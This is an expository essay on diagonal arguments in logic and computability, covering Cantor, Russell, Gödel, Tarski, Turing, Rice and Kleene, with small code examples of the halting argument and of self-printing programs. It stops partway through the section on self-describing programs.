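# Diagonal arguments and the limits of machine self-representation

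## Diagonal arguments and four senses of self-representation

A diagonal argument is a method of proof in mathematics and logic. It starts with a list of items, each of which assigns a value to every item on the list, including itself. Taking the value each item assigns to itself and changing it gives a new assignment that matches no item on the list. Georg Cantor published the best-known version in 1891 to prove that some infinite collections are larger than others. In the 1930s, Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski and Alan Turing applied the method to formal systems and machines that are given descriptions of themselves. Gödel found a limit on proof, Tarski a limit on defining truth, and Turing a limit on predicting whether a computation will stop.

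Whether those theorems imply that no machine can represent itself completely depends on what "represent itself" means. The phrase covers at least four different abilities. Distinguishing them requires some tools, and the oldest is a table.

### Cantor's table

In 1891 Cantor, in *On an elementary question in set theory*, considered infinite sequences of two symbols, m and w, and proved that no list of such sequences, even an infinite list, contains them all. With 0 and 1 in place of his letters, and three rows in place of infinitely many, the idea looks like this:

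| | column 0 | column 1 | column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| row 0 | **0** | 0 | 1 |
| row 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 |
| row 2 | 1 | 0 | **0** |
| flipped diagonal | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal, in bold, reads 0, 1, 0. Flipping each digit gives 1, 0, 1. Row 0 differs from this new sequence only in column 0, row 1 only in column 1, and row 2 only in column 2. In this example, each row matches the new sequence as closely as it can, since flipping the diagonal guarantees a difference at the row's diagonal entry.

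A table with three rows must leave out some sequences, because there are eight sequences of three binary digits. This counting argument does not work for an infinite list, but the diagonal argument does. If the flipped sequence were the 500th row of Cantor's list, it would have to match that row in the 500th place, where it was constructed to differ. Adding the missing sequence to the list does not help, because the new list has a flipped diagonal that is also missing. In the small table, a fourth row needs a fourth column. The new flipped diagonal still starts 1, 0, 1, and its last digit is the opposite of the new row's last digit, so it differs from all four rows.

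At the end of the paper, Cantor gave a version of the argument that doesn't use a list. He took all the functions that assign 0 or 1 to each real number between 0 and 1, and supposed that each had a real number z as its label, so that a single function φ(x, z) would give them all. A function that differs from φ(x, x) at every x has no label. This version doesn't require the functions to be in order, so it works for any set of labels.

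### The argument in sets

Let A be any set and B a set of possible values. A representation table is a function E that takes two elements a and x of A and returns a value E(a, x) in B. Each a gives one row, in which E(a, x) is the value that the item with index a assigns to x. An operation g on B maps each value in B to a value in B, as the flip turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. A fixed point of g is a value b such that g(b) = b.

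The general claim is that if every function from A to B appears among the rows of E, then every operation g on B has a fixed point. Higuchi (2026), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, gives a proof that comes to four lines:

1. Define the diagonal function h(x) = g(E(x, x)).
2. Since h is a function from A to B, some row a equals it: E(a, x) = h(x) for every x.
3. Put x = a. Then E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)).
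4. So b = E(a, a) satisfies g(b) = b.

Cantor's result is the contrapositive of this argument. The flip has no fixed point because it changes 0 to 1 and 1 to 0, so no table of zeros and ones has every function among its rows, and h is one that is missing. Any other operation without a fixed point also works, such as adding one to a whole number. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* treats the two directions as a pair of theorems, one for proving that something is missing and the other for producing a fixed point. Both go back to F. William Lawvere, who proved a far more general version in 1969.

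For ordinary sets, the second direction almost never applies. If B has two or more elements, some operation on B has no fixed point, such as the one that sends a chosen element to a different element and every other element to the chosen one. It follows, as Higuchi shows, that a full table exists only when A has at least one element and B has exactly one. In that case every entry is the same symbol, and the table contains every function from A to B. The second direction becomes useful when the table has to contain only some of the functions, such as those a program can compute. The proof also assumes much more than it needs. It uses only the row for h, so it still works if the table lacks many other rows.

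Even the diagonal is optional. Yanofsky points out that the new row must differ from each existing row in at least one column, but that this column need not have the same number as the row. In the small table, the new row can differ from row 1 in column 0, from row 2 in column 1, and from row 0 in column 2. The entries in those places are 1, 0, 1, and none of them is on the diagonal. Flipping them gives 0, 1, 0, which again matches no row. Yanofsky asks whether self-reference plays a part in such proofs and leaves the question open. The doubt seems fair for a bare table, where the proof shows only that a row is missing. Self-reference comes in when a row's index describes the thing whose behaviour the row records.

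### Russell's paradox

Bertrand Russell found a case where the index and the thing it indexes are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox* dates the discovery to the late spring of 1901, when he was studying Cantor's proof that there is no largest infinite size. Russell believed there was a class of everything, which should have had the largest size, and he applied Cantor's reasoning to it.

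Let the rows and the columns both be all sets, and let E(a, x) be 1 if x is a member of a, and 0 otherwise. Each set is then its own index. The diagonal entry E(x, x) records whether x is a member of itself, and the flipped diagonal is 1 for exactly those sets that are not members of themselves. Under the set theory of the time, any well-defined condition determined a set, a principle now known as unrestricted comprehension. This guaranteed a row for the flipped diagonal, namely the set R of all sets that are not members of themselves. Setting x = R, as in the third line of the proof, shows that R is a member of itself if and only if it is not.

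The calculation is Cantor's. Cantor assumed a complete list in order to refute it, but set theorists before Russell held that every condition defines a set of all the things that satisfy it, which committed them to the missing row. Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege about the problem on 16 June 1902, when the second volume of Frege's work on the foundations of arithmetic was already in press, and Frege hastily added an appendix. Later set theorists gave up the principle. In ordinary set theory, as Higuchi explains, a condition only picks out a subset of a set that one already has.

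The same reasoning works without sets. If a village's barber is himself a villager and shaves all and only the villagers who do not shave themselves, then he shaves himself if and only if he does not. So no such village exists. Yanofsky remarks that people accept this calmly but are disheartened when a collection is not a set, although the two conclusions are of the same kind.

### Encodings, theories and programs

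A set can be a member of a set, but a formula about numbers is not a number, and a program that adds numbers expects numbers as input. For such a system to take its own formulas, proofs, programs or machine states as input, it needs an encoding, a rule that assigns each of them a number or string. One common rule for formulas uses prime numbers. If the symbol "0" has the number 1 and the symbol "=" has the number 2, the formula "0 = 0" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factoring 90 recovers the formula. Proofs are sequences of formulas, so they get numbers in the same way. The essential requirement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, is that the coding routine be purely mechanical.

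Programs are easier to encode because a program is already text. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* describes how Gödel encoded theorems about numbers as numbers, and how Turing then did the same for operations on numbers. A trained neural network can also be encoded, since a file containing its architecture and its weights, a long list of numbers, is a string of bits. The network can take that whole string as input at once only if it accepts inputs that long.

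An encoding codes a formula by its wording, not its meaning. Higuchi stresses that two provably equivalent formulas still have different codes. A statement about codes can therefore be true of one formula and false of the other.

A formal theory is a set of axioms that a program can list, together with everything that follows from them by fixed rules. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is the usual example. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Proof is different from truth, because a machine can check a proof line by line, while the truth of a sentence of arithmetic depends on the numbers themselves. Since proofs can be coded as numbers, the claim that a given sentence has a proof is a claim about numbers, and the theory's own language can express it.

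Every program is a finite text, so one can list all programs, shorter before longer and alphabetically within each length. A program's place in that list can serve as its index. Turing observed in *On Computable Numbers* (1936) that the computable numbers are enumerable for this reason.

A program may also run forever on some inputs, so the function it computes may be partial, meaning that it has no value on those inputs. Let E(e, x) be the output of program e on input x, with the entry left blank if the program never stops. Suppose a program takes x, runs program x on x, and returns 1 if the output is 0 and 0 if it is anything else. This program is on the list, with some index p. Given p as input, it must first run itself on p, and that run must do the same, so it never returns an answer. The entry at row p, column p is therefore blank, and there is no contradiction. A single program can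 compute every entry that isn't blank, because it can run any other program from its text. But Higuchi proves by the diagonal argument that no program can produce a table without blanks whose rows include every 0-or-1 function that some program computes on all inputs.

### Four things "a system represents itself" can mean

In one sense, self-representation means that a system contains or can produce a full description of itself. Higuchi gives a short Python program that outputs exactly its own source text without opening the file that stores it. Such a description is a string, and a system can have it without being able to answer every question about what the string does.

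Another sense is that the system can predict its own output, meaning it can state what it will return on an input before returning it. This is trivial for a program that always returns 7, even when asked what it will return. The hard cases are those where the output depends on the prediction, as with a program that takes a forecast of its own answer and returns something different.

A system with a language may also be able to state which of its own sentences are true, which it has proved, or which it knows. These are three different requirements. A theory with a false axiom proves things that are not true, whereas knowledge is factive, meaning that whatever is known is true. A sentence can refer to itself without causing a paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) compares the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", with "This sentence contains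 four words". The liar sentence leads to a contradiction whether one takes it as true or as not true. The other sentence refers to itself just as directly but is simply false, since it contains five words.

The last sense comes from the table. Let A be the set of the system's possible states. The system represents itself in this sense if the table has a row for every yes-or-no function on A, so that each way of sorting the states into yes and no is represented by some state. A device with ten on-off switches has 1,024 states, and ten binary digits are enough to record which one it is in. But there are 2 to the power 1,024 yes-or-no functions on those states, a number with 309 digits, and the table has only 1,024 rows.

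Yanofsky concludes from his examples that "there will be trouble when things deal with their own properties". That is too broad if it covers all four senses of self-representation, and his own paper includes a machine that always outputs its own description. The diagonal results apply to each sense differently. Cantor's argument shows that no system can have a row for every function if there are at least two possible values. For sentences, Tarski's theorem concerns truth and Gödel's theorems concern proof, and their conclusions differ. The nearest classical result on prediction is Turing's proof that no single program can tell, for every program and input, whether the run will stop. A diagonal construction can, however, supply a full self-description.

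## 1931–1936: Gödel on proof, Tarski on truth, Turing on halting

In the 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert proposed to secure mathematics by expressing it in formal theories and proving them consistent through elementary reasoning about their formulas. He also expected these theories to be complete, meaning that each would prove either the sentence or its negation for every sentence in its language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, Hilbert assumed in 1928 that Peano arithmetic and other standard theories were complete. He also wanted a mechanical method for determining whether a formula of pure logic is valid. The problem of finding one is known as the Entscheidungsproblem, or decision problem.

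Completeness would have given arithmetic a decision method. To find out whether a sentence follows from the axioms, one could run a program that lists the theory's proofs until it reached a proof of the sentence or of its negation. Gödel's theorems of 1931 ruled out completeness and, on the usual view, the kind of consistency proof Hilbert had in mind. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing independently proved that the decision problem has no solution. Tarski's theorem on truth, published in 1933, did not settle any of Hilbert's questions, but it has the shortest proof of the three.

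### How a theory handles facts about its own formulas

Gödel (1931), in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems*, encoded formulas and proofs as numbers, so that claims about proofs became claims about arithmetic. Logicians usually write ⌜A⌝ for the code of a formula A. An encoding only lets a theory refer to its formulas, and the theory must also be able to prove things about them.

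A formula A(x) represents a set of numbers in a theory T if T proves A(n) for every number n in the set and the negation of A(n) for every n outside it. For example, "there is a y such that y + y = x" represents the even numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that any set whose membership a program can decide has such a formula, even in Robinson arithmetic, a very weak theory with seven axioms about adding one, addition and multiplication. A program can check a proof, so T has a formula Prf(x, y) that represents the relation "x is the code of a proof in T of the formula with code y". The provability predicate Prov(y) is then the formula "there is an x such that Prf(x, y)".

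T can prove or refute each instance of Prf, but it may be unable to do the same for the provability predicate, Prov. If A has a proof, T can check that proof, and so T proves Prov(⌜A⌝). If A has no proof, T can prove of each particular number that it is not the code of a proof of A, but T may be unable to prove that no number is.

A sentence such as Prov(⌜A⌝) is a Σ₁ sentence, meaning it asserts that there is a number with some property that a finite calculation can confirm or rule out for any given number. T can prove every true Σ₁ sentence by checking an example, but it may be unable to refute a false one.

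### The diagonal lemma

Gödel needed a sentence about its own code. Such a sentence can contain instructions for computing its code, but not the numeral for it. In the standard language of arithmetic, the numeral for a number n is a 0 followed by n strokes, and in the usual encodings a formula's code is larger than the number of symbols in it. A sentence containing the numeral for its own code would therefore have to be longer than itself.

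The instructions use substitution. Let sub(n, m) be the code of the formula obtained by replacing the variable in the formula with code n by the numeral for m. If "x is even" had the code 522, then sub(522, 7) would be the code of "7 is even", and sub(522, 522) would be the code of "522 is even". Because sub can be computed mechanically, T has a formula S(n, m, y) that represents the relation "y = sub(n, m)".

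The diagonal lemma states that for any formula A(y) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that T proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝), where the arrow means "if and only if". The proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* sets out in full, goes as follows:

1. Let B(x) be the formula "there is a y such that S(x, x, y) and A(y)". It states that sub(x, x) has the property A.
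2. B(x) is a formula, so it has a code. Call this code k.
3. Let D be the sentence B(k), which states that sub(k, k) has the property A.
4. D is the result of putting the numeral for k into the formula with code k. So sub(k, k) is the code of D.
5. T can carry out this calculation and prove that ⌜D⌝ is the only y for which S(k, k, y) holds. So T proves that D holds if and only if A(⌜D⌝) does.

In a representation table with formulas as rows and codes as columns, D is the entry at row k, column k. The result is not paradoxical. If A(y) is "y is odd", the lemma gives a sentence that is true exactly when its own code is odd, which depends on the encoding. Gödel proved the lemma only for the provability predicate, and Rudolf Carnap apparently first found the general form in 1934.

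Many accounts describe D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has the property A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such phrases misleading, because the lemma only shows that T can prove D and A(⌜D⌝) equivalent. The two are different strings with different codes, and the proof does not show that they have the same meaning. The theorems that follow need only the equivalence.

### The first incompleteness theorem

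Let A(y) be "not Prov(y)". The lemma supplies a sentence G, the Gödel sentence of T, for which T proves

G ↔ not Prov(⌜G⌝).

Suppose T proves G. Then T can check that proof, so T proves Prov(⌜G⌝). But T also proves "not Prov(⌜G⌝)" from G and the equivalence, so T is inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove G.

Suppose instead that T proves the negation of G. By the equivalence, T then proves Prov(⌜G⌝), the claim that some number is the code of a proof of G. If T is consistent, there is no such number, and T proves of each individual number that it does not code a proof of G. This is not an inconsistency, because any proof of a contradiction is finite and cannot use all of these infinitely many refutations. The second half of the theorem therefore needs the additional assumption that T proves no false simple existence claims. Higuchi states the two assumptions separately,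 using consistency to show that G is unprovable and this limited soundness to show that its negation is unprovable.

Gödel's own assumption, which he called ω-consistency, was somewhat stronger. He required that there be no formula A(x) for which T proves "there is an x such that A(x)" while also refuting A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. This condition has the advantage of being defined only in terms of proofs. The philosophers around Gödel in Vienna were suspicious of the notion of truth, and he worked hard to keep it out of his argument.

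In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency is enough for both halves if one changes the sentence. His predicate Prov*(x) states that some number y codes a proof of x and no number smaller than y codes a proof of the negation of x. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence R equivalent to "not Prov*(⌜R⌝)". Let T be consistent. If T proves R by a proof with code n, then T also proves that none of the finitely many numbers below n codes a proof of the negation of R. So T proves Prov*(⌜R⌝) and hence the negation of R, which contradicts its consistency. If T instead proves the negation of R by a proof with code m, then T proves Prov*(⌜R⌝), so it proves that some y codes a proof of R and no smaller number codes a proof of the negation. This y can't be greater than m, because m codes a proof of the negation. But T also proves that no number up to m codes a proof of R, which again contradicts its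 consistency. Rosser's comparison of proof codes replaces the infinite search that Gödel's argument left open with a finite one.

If T is consistent, then G is true, because G is equivalent to the statement that no number is the code of a proof of G, and the first half of the theorem shows that no such number exists. The theorem concerns proof in one particular theory, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects popular accounts in which Gödel found truths that nobody can prove. Any sentence is provable in some theory, for instance one that has it as an axiom. Adding G to T gives a stronger theory in which G has a one-line proof, but the new theory has a different provability predicate and a new Gödel sentence. Similarly, adding the missing item to Cantor's list leaves another item missing.

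The theorem has three hypotheses, and each is necessary. The theory must be consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence and is therefore complete. A program must be able to list the theory's axioms. A theory that takes all true sentences of arithmetic as axioms is complete and consistent, but no program can list them. The theory must also contain enough arithmetic. Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that the theory of the whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, and Thoralf Skolem did the same for multiplication alone in 1930. Tarski later proved that a theory of the real numbers with both operations is complete. Although the whole numbers are among the reals, no formula in the language of that theory defines them.

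Gödel sentences are enormous formulas of no interest in themselves. Logicians have since found more natural examples of sentences that particular theories cannot prove. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that sequences of numbers built by a certain rule always end at zero, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. Their result concerns Peano arithmetic, while Gödel's method mechanically produces an unprovable sentence for any theory that meets the hypotheses of his theorem.

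### The second incompleteness theorem

A theory T that can express provability can also express its own consistency. Let Con(T) be the sentence "not Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝)". Gödel's second theorem states that if T is consistent and contains a little more arithmetic than the first theorem requires, then T does not prove Con(T).

The proof of the second theorem repeats the first half of the previous proof inside T. That argument showed that if T is consistent, then G has no proof. The main work is formalising a proof that if T is consistent, then G (Detlefsen 1998, *Gödel's theorems*). T then proves Con(T) → G. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which the first theorem rules out. Gödel announced the first theorem at a conference in Königsberg on 7 September 1930. John von Neumann, who was in the audience, worked out the second independently and wrote to Gödel about it on 20 November.

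For the argument to go through inside T, the provability predicate must satisfy further conditions. Martin Löb gave the version now in use in 1955, in the same paper as the theorem that bears his name. For all sentences A and B:

1. If T proves A, then T proves Prov(⌜A⌝).
2. T proves Prov(⌜A⌝) → Prov(⌜Prov(⌜A⌝)⌝).
3. T proves Prov(⌜A → B⌝) → (Prov(⌜A⌝) → Prov(⌜B⌝)).

The second condition requires T to prove, in general form, what the first condition states about T. The third expresses the rule of inference from A and "if A then B" to B. With these conditions, one can reason in T as follows. Suppose G has a proof. Then, by the second condition, Prov(⌜G⌝) has a proof too. But T proves that G implies "not Prov(⌜G⌝)", so by the first and third conditions "not Prov(⌜G⌝)" also has a proof. By the third condition, these two proofs yield a proof of 0 = 1. So if 0 = 1 has no proof, then G has no proof,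 and the statement that G has no proof is equivalent to G.

Rosser's predicate shows that the conditions matter. If T is consistent, Prov* holds of exactly the same codes as Prov, yet T easily proves "not Prov*(⌜0 = 1⌝)". T has a proof, with some code n, that 0 is not 1, and T can also prove that no number up to n codes a proof of 0 = 1. Any proof of 0 = 1 would therefore have a larger code than an existing proof of its negation, and Prov* does not count such proofs. None of these steps requires T to prove anything about its own consistency. The logician Solomon Feferman made the general point in 1960 that the first theorem depends only on which sentences the predicate applies to, while the second also depends on how the predicate is written, because the sentence Con(T) has to express that T is consistent.

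A consistent theory can prove that it is inconsistent. Let T′ be T with the negation of G added as an axiom. If T is consistent, so is T′, because T does not prove G. The new axiom implies that there is a proof of G in T. That proof would also be a proof in T′, where its conclusion contradicts the new axiom, so T′ proves that T′ is inconsistent. T′ is therefore a consistent theory that proves a false simple existence claim. T′ also refutes its own Gödel sentence, which is why Gödel could not rely on consistency alone for the second half of his theorem.

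Such a theory can be consistent because its axioms do not uniquely describe the whole numbers. They can hold in structures that contain further elements after 0, 1, 2 and so on. In a structure where the axioms of T′ hold, one of these further elements satisfies the formula Prf(x, ⌜G⌝). No ordinary number satisfies it, and this element does not correspond to any proof that someone could write down.

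The second theorem does not rule out proving T's consistency by other means. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic using a principle of induction that extends beyond the whole numbers. Gödel's theorem implies that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this principle. Such a proof reassures only those who trust the principle more than the theory. Even without Gödel's result, a proof of Con(T) in T would have been poor evidence of consistency, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency.

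### Tarski's theorem on truth

A truth predicate for a language should satisfy what Tarski took to be a minimal requirement. For every sentence A of the language,

Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A.

A truth predicate Tr should hold of the code of "2 + 2 = 4" if and only if 2 + 2 = 4. Tarski required a definition of truth to imply every equivalence of this form. He proved that no consistent theory T with enough arithmetic has a formula Tr(y) in its own language for which T proves all these equivalences.

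Suppose T has such a formula. Applying the diagonal lemma to "not Tr(y)" gives a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ not Tr(⌜L⌝). L is a formal counterpart of the liar sentence. Applying the schema to L gives L ↔ Tr(⌜L⌝). Together they give Tr(⌜L⌝) ↔ not Tr(⌜L⌝), so T is inconsistent.

This proof doesn't assume that a program can list the axioms of T, so the theorem applies to theories that Gödel's does not cover. In particular, T can be the set of all true sentences of arithmetic. If some formula of arithmetic held of exactly the codes of true sentences, every instance of the schema would be true, and T would contain them all. The theorem rules this out because T is consistent, so no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth.

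Unlike truth, provability in T can be defined in arithmetic, by the formula Prov, so the provable sentences and the true sentences are different sets. If everything T proves is true, then some true sentence has no proof in T. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gödel first reached incompleteness this way. In 1930 he was trying to advance Hilbert's programme by reducing the consistency of analysis to that of arithmetic. He needed a definition of truth, ran into the liar paradox and concluded that truth could not be defined in arithmetic. The argument is short, but it doesn't give an example of a true sentence without a proof.

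L leads to a contradiction, while G is merely a sentence that T does not settle. L is equivalent to the denial that its own code is true, and G to the denial that its own code is provable. The schema for truth gives L a second equivalence that conflicts with the first, but there is no such schema for provability. T proves Prov(⌜A⌝) whenever it proves A, but it does not in general prove that Prov(⌜A⌝) implies A. If it did, it would prove this implication for 0 = 1, and since it refutes 0 = 1, it would prove its own consistency.

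Tarski's theorem leaves several kinds of truth predicate available, including those that cover only some sentences. For equations between particular numbers, a program can decide truth by calculating both sides, so a formula of arithmetic can define it. No program can decide truth for simple existence claims, but a formula can still define it as the existence of a number for which the calculation succeeds. This formula is itself a simple existence claim, but its negation isn't, and neither is the sentence L that the diagonal lemma builds from the negation. The restricted schema therefore doesn't apply to L, and no contradiction follows. The same approach works for sentences with any fixed number of alternations between "for all" and "there is", but each added alternation requires a more complex formula, and no single formula covers all such sentences.

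Another option is to define truth in a stronger language. One can add a new symbol Tr to the language of arithmetic, together with the schema for all sentences that don't contain Tr. Any liar sentence built with Tr contains it, so the schema does not apply. Tarski called the language under discussion the object language and the language used to define truth the metalanguage. His theorem implies that the two cannot be the same. Set theory, for example, can define truth for arithmetic but not for itself. Higuchi adds that the theorem also permits partial truth predicates in the same language that need not satisfy every instance of the schema.

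### Turing's universal machine and the halting problem

Hilbert's decision problem asked for a mechanical method. Proving that no such method exists requires a definition of "mechanical", which is unnecessary if someone presents a method that everyone recognises as mechanical. Turing provided the definition with an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, according to a finite table of instructions. He defined the computable numbers as those whose decimals are "calculable by finite means". Church and Gödel proposed other definitions at about the same time, and all of them turned out to be equivalent. Gödel regarded Turing's analysis as especially important. The analysis also let logicians state the incompleteness theorem in full generality. In 1931 there was no precise account of what an arbitrary formal theory was, so Gödel proved the theorem for one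 comprehensive theory and a class of its extensions.

Since a machine's instructions are a finite text, another machine can read them. Turing described a universal machine, whose tape holds the encoded instructions of some machine M and M's input. The universal machine looks up M's next instruction, carries it out on a copy of M's tape, and repeats this for as long as M would run. One fixed table of instructions is therefore enough for any computation. Every general-purpose computer works the same way, apart from its limited memory.

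Turing then applied the diagonal method. His own version asked whether a machine will go on printing digits for ever, but textbooks now ask whether a program will stop. Suppose someone has written a program halts(p, x) that always returns an answer: true if program p stops on input x, and false if it runs for ever. Then it takes only a few more lines to write this program:

```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
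        while True: pass    # run for ever
    else:
        return 0
```

Let c be the text of contrary, including the text of halts, and suppose contrary runs on c. If halts(c, c) returns true, contrary enters the endless loop and never stops. If halts(c, c) returns false, contrary returns 0 and stops. The answer is wrong in both cases, so no program correctly determines, for every program and every input, whether the program stops on that input.

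The argument assumes that `halts` always returns an answer. Without that requirement, a simple substitute can run `p` on `x` and return true if the run ends. It never returns a wrong answer, but it returns no answer when `p` runs forever. If `contrary` uses this substitute, its run on `c` never ends, and no contradiction arises. Similarly, a program can list every pair of a program and an input for which the run ends, but no program can decide for every pair whether it is on the list.

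The theorem doesn't make any single case undecidable. For a given program and input, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct, though it may be hard to know which. For many programs, a mathematician can also prove whether they stop. And a program can always determine whether p stops on x within a million steps by running p on x for that many steps.

### Why the universal machine is possible

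The universal machine computes a table with a row for every program and a blank wherever a run never ends. The blanks make such a table possible despite the diagonal argument. Flipping 0 and 1 leaves a blank unchanged, so the blank is a fixed point of the flip, and the flipped diagonal can be a row of the table. If a program could decide which runs halt, another program could use it to fill every blank with a 0. This would produce a table without blanks that still had a row for every program, which the diagonal argument rules out.

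Gödel thought this set computability apart from the other notions. Mathematicians had been able to define provability and definability only relative to a particular formal language, and diagonalising over what one theory proves, or one language defines, leads to a stronger theory or language. In remarks at Princeton in 1946, he said that "by a kind of miracle" computability needs no such division into levels, and that "the diagonal procedure does not lead outside the defined notion". The blanks explain why it does not, but no general method can determine whether a program that is still running will eventually return an answer or leave a blank.

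### From halting back to logic

The halting theorem settles the decision problem. A formula of logic can describe a machine's behaviour, so a method for deciding which formulas are valid would also decide which machines stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another proof that is closer to Gödel's work. Robinson arithmetic has only seven axioms, so one can join them into a single sentence Q. A sentence B follows from the axioms if and only if "if Q then B" is a truth of pure logic. No program can decide what follows from these axioms. If one could, some formula would represent the set of theorems, and a Gödel sentence built from that formula would lead to a contradiction. So no program can decide the truths of pure logic either.

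Incompleteness also follows from the halting theorem, without a sentence that refers to its own unprovability. Sayed Ahmed (2018), in *Hilbert's tenth problem, Gödel's incompleteness, Halting problem, a unifying perspective*, derives a version of the incompleteness theorem from the existence of a set that a program can list but no program can decide. Let K be the set of programs that stop when given their own text as input, and let T be a theory with true axioms that a program can list. If T could prove, for every program outside K, that the program is outside K, one could decide membership in K by running each program on its own text while searching for a proof in T that it never stops. Since K is undecidable, some program never stops on its own text although T cannot prove this. The proof uses a diagonal argument only to show that K is undecidable.

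The unprovable facts can look ordinary. Julia Robinson, Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Yuri Matiyasevich showed, in work completed in 1970, that for any set of whole numbers a program can list, there is a polynomial equation with a parameter n that has a whole-number solution exactly when n is in the set. It follows that for any theory of the kind Gödel considered, provided it proves no false simple existence claims, some polynomial equation has no whole-number solution, but the theory cannot prove this.

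### Rice's theorem

Halting is one of many questions about programs that no program can answer in general. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that the same holds for every property of the partial function a program computes, except properties that all programs have or none have. No program can decide for an arbitrary program whether it ever returns 7, whether it stops on every input, or whether it computes the same function as another given program.

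Higuchi shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether it always returns 0. Suppose a program called zero could do this. For any program e and input x, one can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs e on x, and returns 0 once that run ends. If e stops on x, the new program returns 0 on every input. If e runs for ever on x, the new program never returns anything. Writing the new program is mechanical and doesn't require running it, so one could find out whether e stops on x by passing the new program's text to zero. That would solve the halting problem, so zero can't exist.

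The general proof changes one step. For any property of the kind Rice considered, we can assume that a program that never returns anything lacks it, because otherwise we can consider the opposite property instead. Some program q has the property. We can write a new program that takes an input z, runs e on x, and, if that run ends, does whatever q does with z. The new program computes the same function as q if e stops on x, and otherwise never returns anything. It therefore has the property exactly when e stops on x, so deciding whether it has the property would also decide whether e stops on x.

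Rice's theorem applies only to properties of the function a program computes. It doesn't cover properties of the source text, such as whether it contains a certain character or is longer than a thousand lines, which a program can easily check. It also doesn't cover running time, since two programs can compute the same function at different speeds. A program can decide whether another program returns an answer to input 0 within a hundred steps by running it for a hundred steps. The theorem also applies only to methods that must be right about every program. A checking tool that may answer "don't know" is still possible, as is a restricted programming language in which every program has the desired property by construction.

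### What a theory and a machine can still do

None of these theorems prevents a theory from describing its own syntax. T has formulas that represent being a formula, being the negation of another formula and following from two formulas by a rule of inference. For every number n and every sentence A, T proves either that n is the code of a proof of A or that it isn't. If a sentence has a proof in T, T proves that it has one, and if a program stops on an input, T proves that too. But T may fail to prove that a search will go on forever without finding anything.

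A language that cannot define its own truth can still define a separate truth predicate for each restricted class of sentences in Tarski's hierarchy of complexity. A universal machine can run every program, including its own. Given its own encoded instructions, followed by a program and an input, it simulates a universal machine running that program. This takes longer than running the program directly but produces the same output.

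## From 1938: self-describing programs and the limits of self-prediction

A universal machine can simulate itself if someone writes its instructions on the tape. In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can use its own text without being given it. For any computation that takes a program's text as one of its inputs, there is a program that carries out that computation on its own text. Logicians now call this result the recursion theorem. Kleene stated and proved it in a couple of lines of a short paper on notation for ordinal numbers.

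A machine that has its own full text may still be unable to work out what it will do before it does it.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

Let f be a program that turns any program into another program and always finishes the job. It might, for example, make the program add one to each of its answers. The theorem states that for every such f there is a program e such that e and f(e) compute the same partial function. On each input, either both return the same value or neither stops. Higuchi's proof, with program texts in place of his numbers, goes as follows:

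1. For any program x, let q(x) be the program that, on input z, first runs x on x's own text. If that run returns the text of a program v, q(x) then runs v on z.
2. Writing out q(x) is mechanical and does not require running x. So there is a program b that takes x and returns f(q(x)), and b always stops.
3. Let e be q(b).
4. On input z, e first runs b on b's own text, which returns f(q(b)). This is f(e). Then e runs f(e) on z, so e and f(e) behave alike.

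Running x on its own text does the same work here as putting a formula's code into the formula did in the diagonal lemma.

The two programs, e and f(e), behave identically but usually have different text. Suppose f takes each program to the next one in the list of all programs. No program is its own successor, but the theorem implies that some two neighbouring programs in the list compute the same function. If f instead modifies each program to add one to its answers, then any answer e returned would have to be one greater than itself, so e never returns an answer on any input.

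The proof constructs e without testing whether two programs behave alike, which by Rice's theorem no program can do in general. Higuchi also proves a version in which f depends on a numerical parameter n, and a single program can compute a suitable e for every n.

### A program that prints itself

Let f(p) be the program that ignores its input and prints the text p. The theorem supplies a program e that behaves like f(e), so e prints e. Programmers call such a program a quine, a name that Douglas Hofstadter took from the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, give one in two lines of the language Python:

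```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s)'
print(s%s)
```

The first line gives the name `s` to the text between the outer quotation marks. In that text, `\n` stands for a line break, so `s` is a template with two lines, `s = %r` and `print(s%%s)`. The template resembles the whole program, with `%r` as a placeholder for the quoted text.

The second line prints `s%s`, which in Python means `s` with its gap filled by `s` itself. Python puts the inserted text in quotation marks and writes its line break as `\n`, so the template's first line becomes an exact copy of the program's first line. Python also turns the template's double percent sign into a single one, so the template's second line becomes `print(s%s)` and the full output is identical to the program.

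A program that quoted its whole text would have to be longer than itself, as would a sentence that contained the numeral for its own code. A quine avoids this by using one piece of text twice, as a template and as the text inserted into it.

A program can also keep its text and work on it:

```
s = 's = %r\nt = s%%s\nprint(len(t))'
t = s%s
print(len(t))
```

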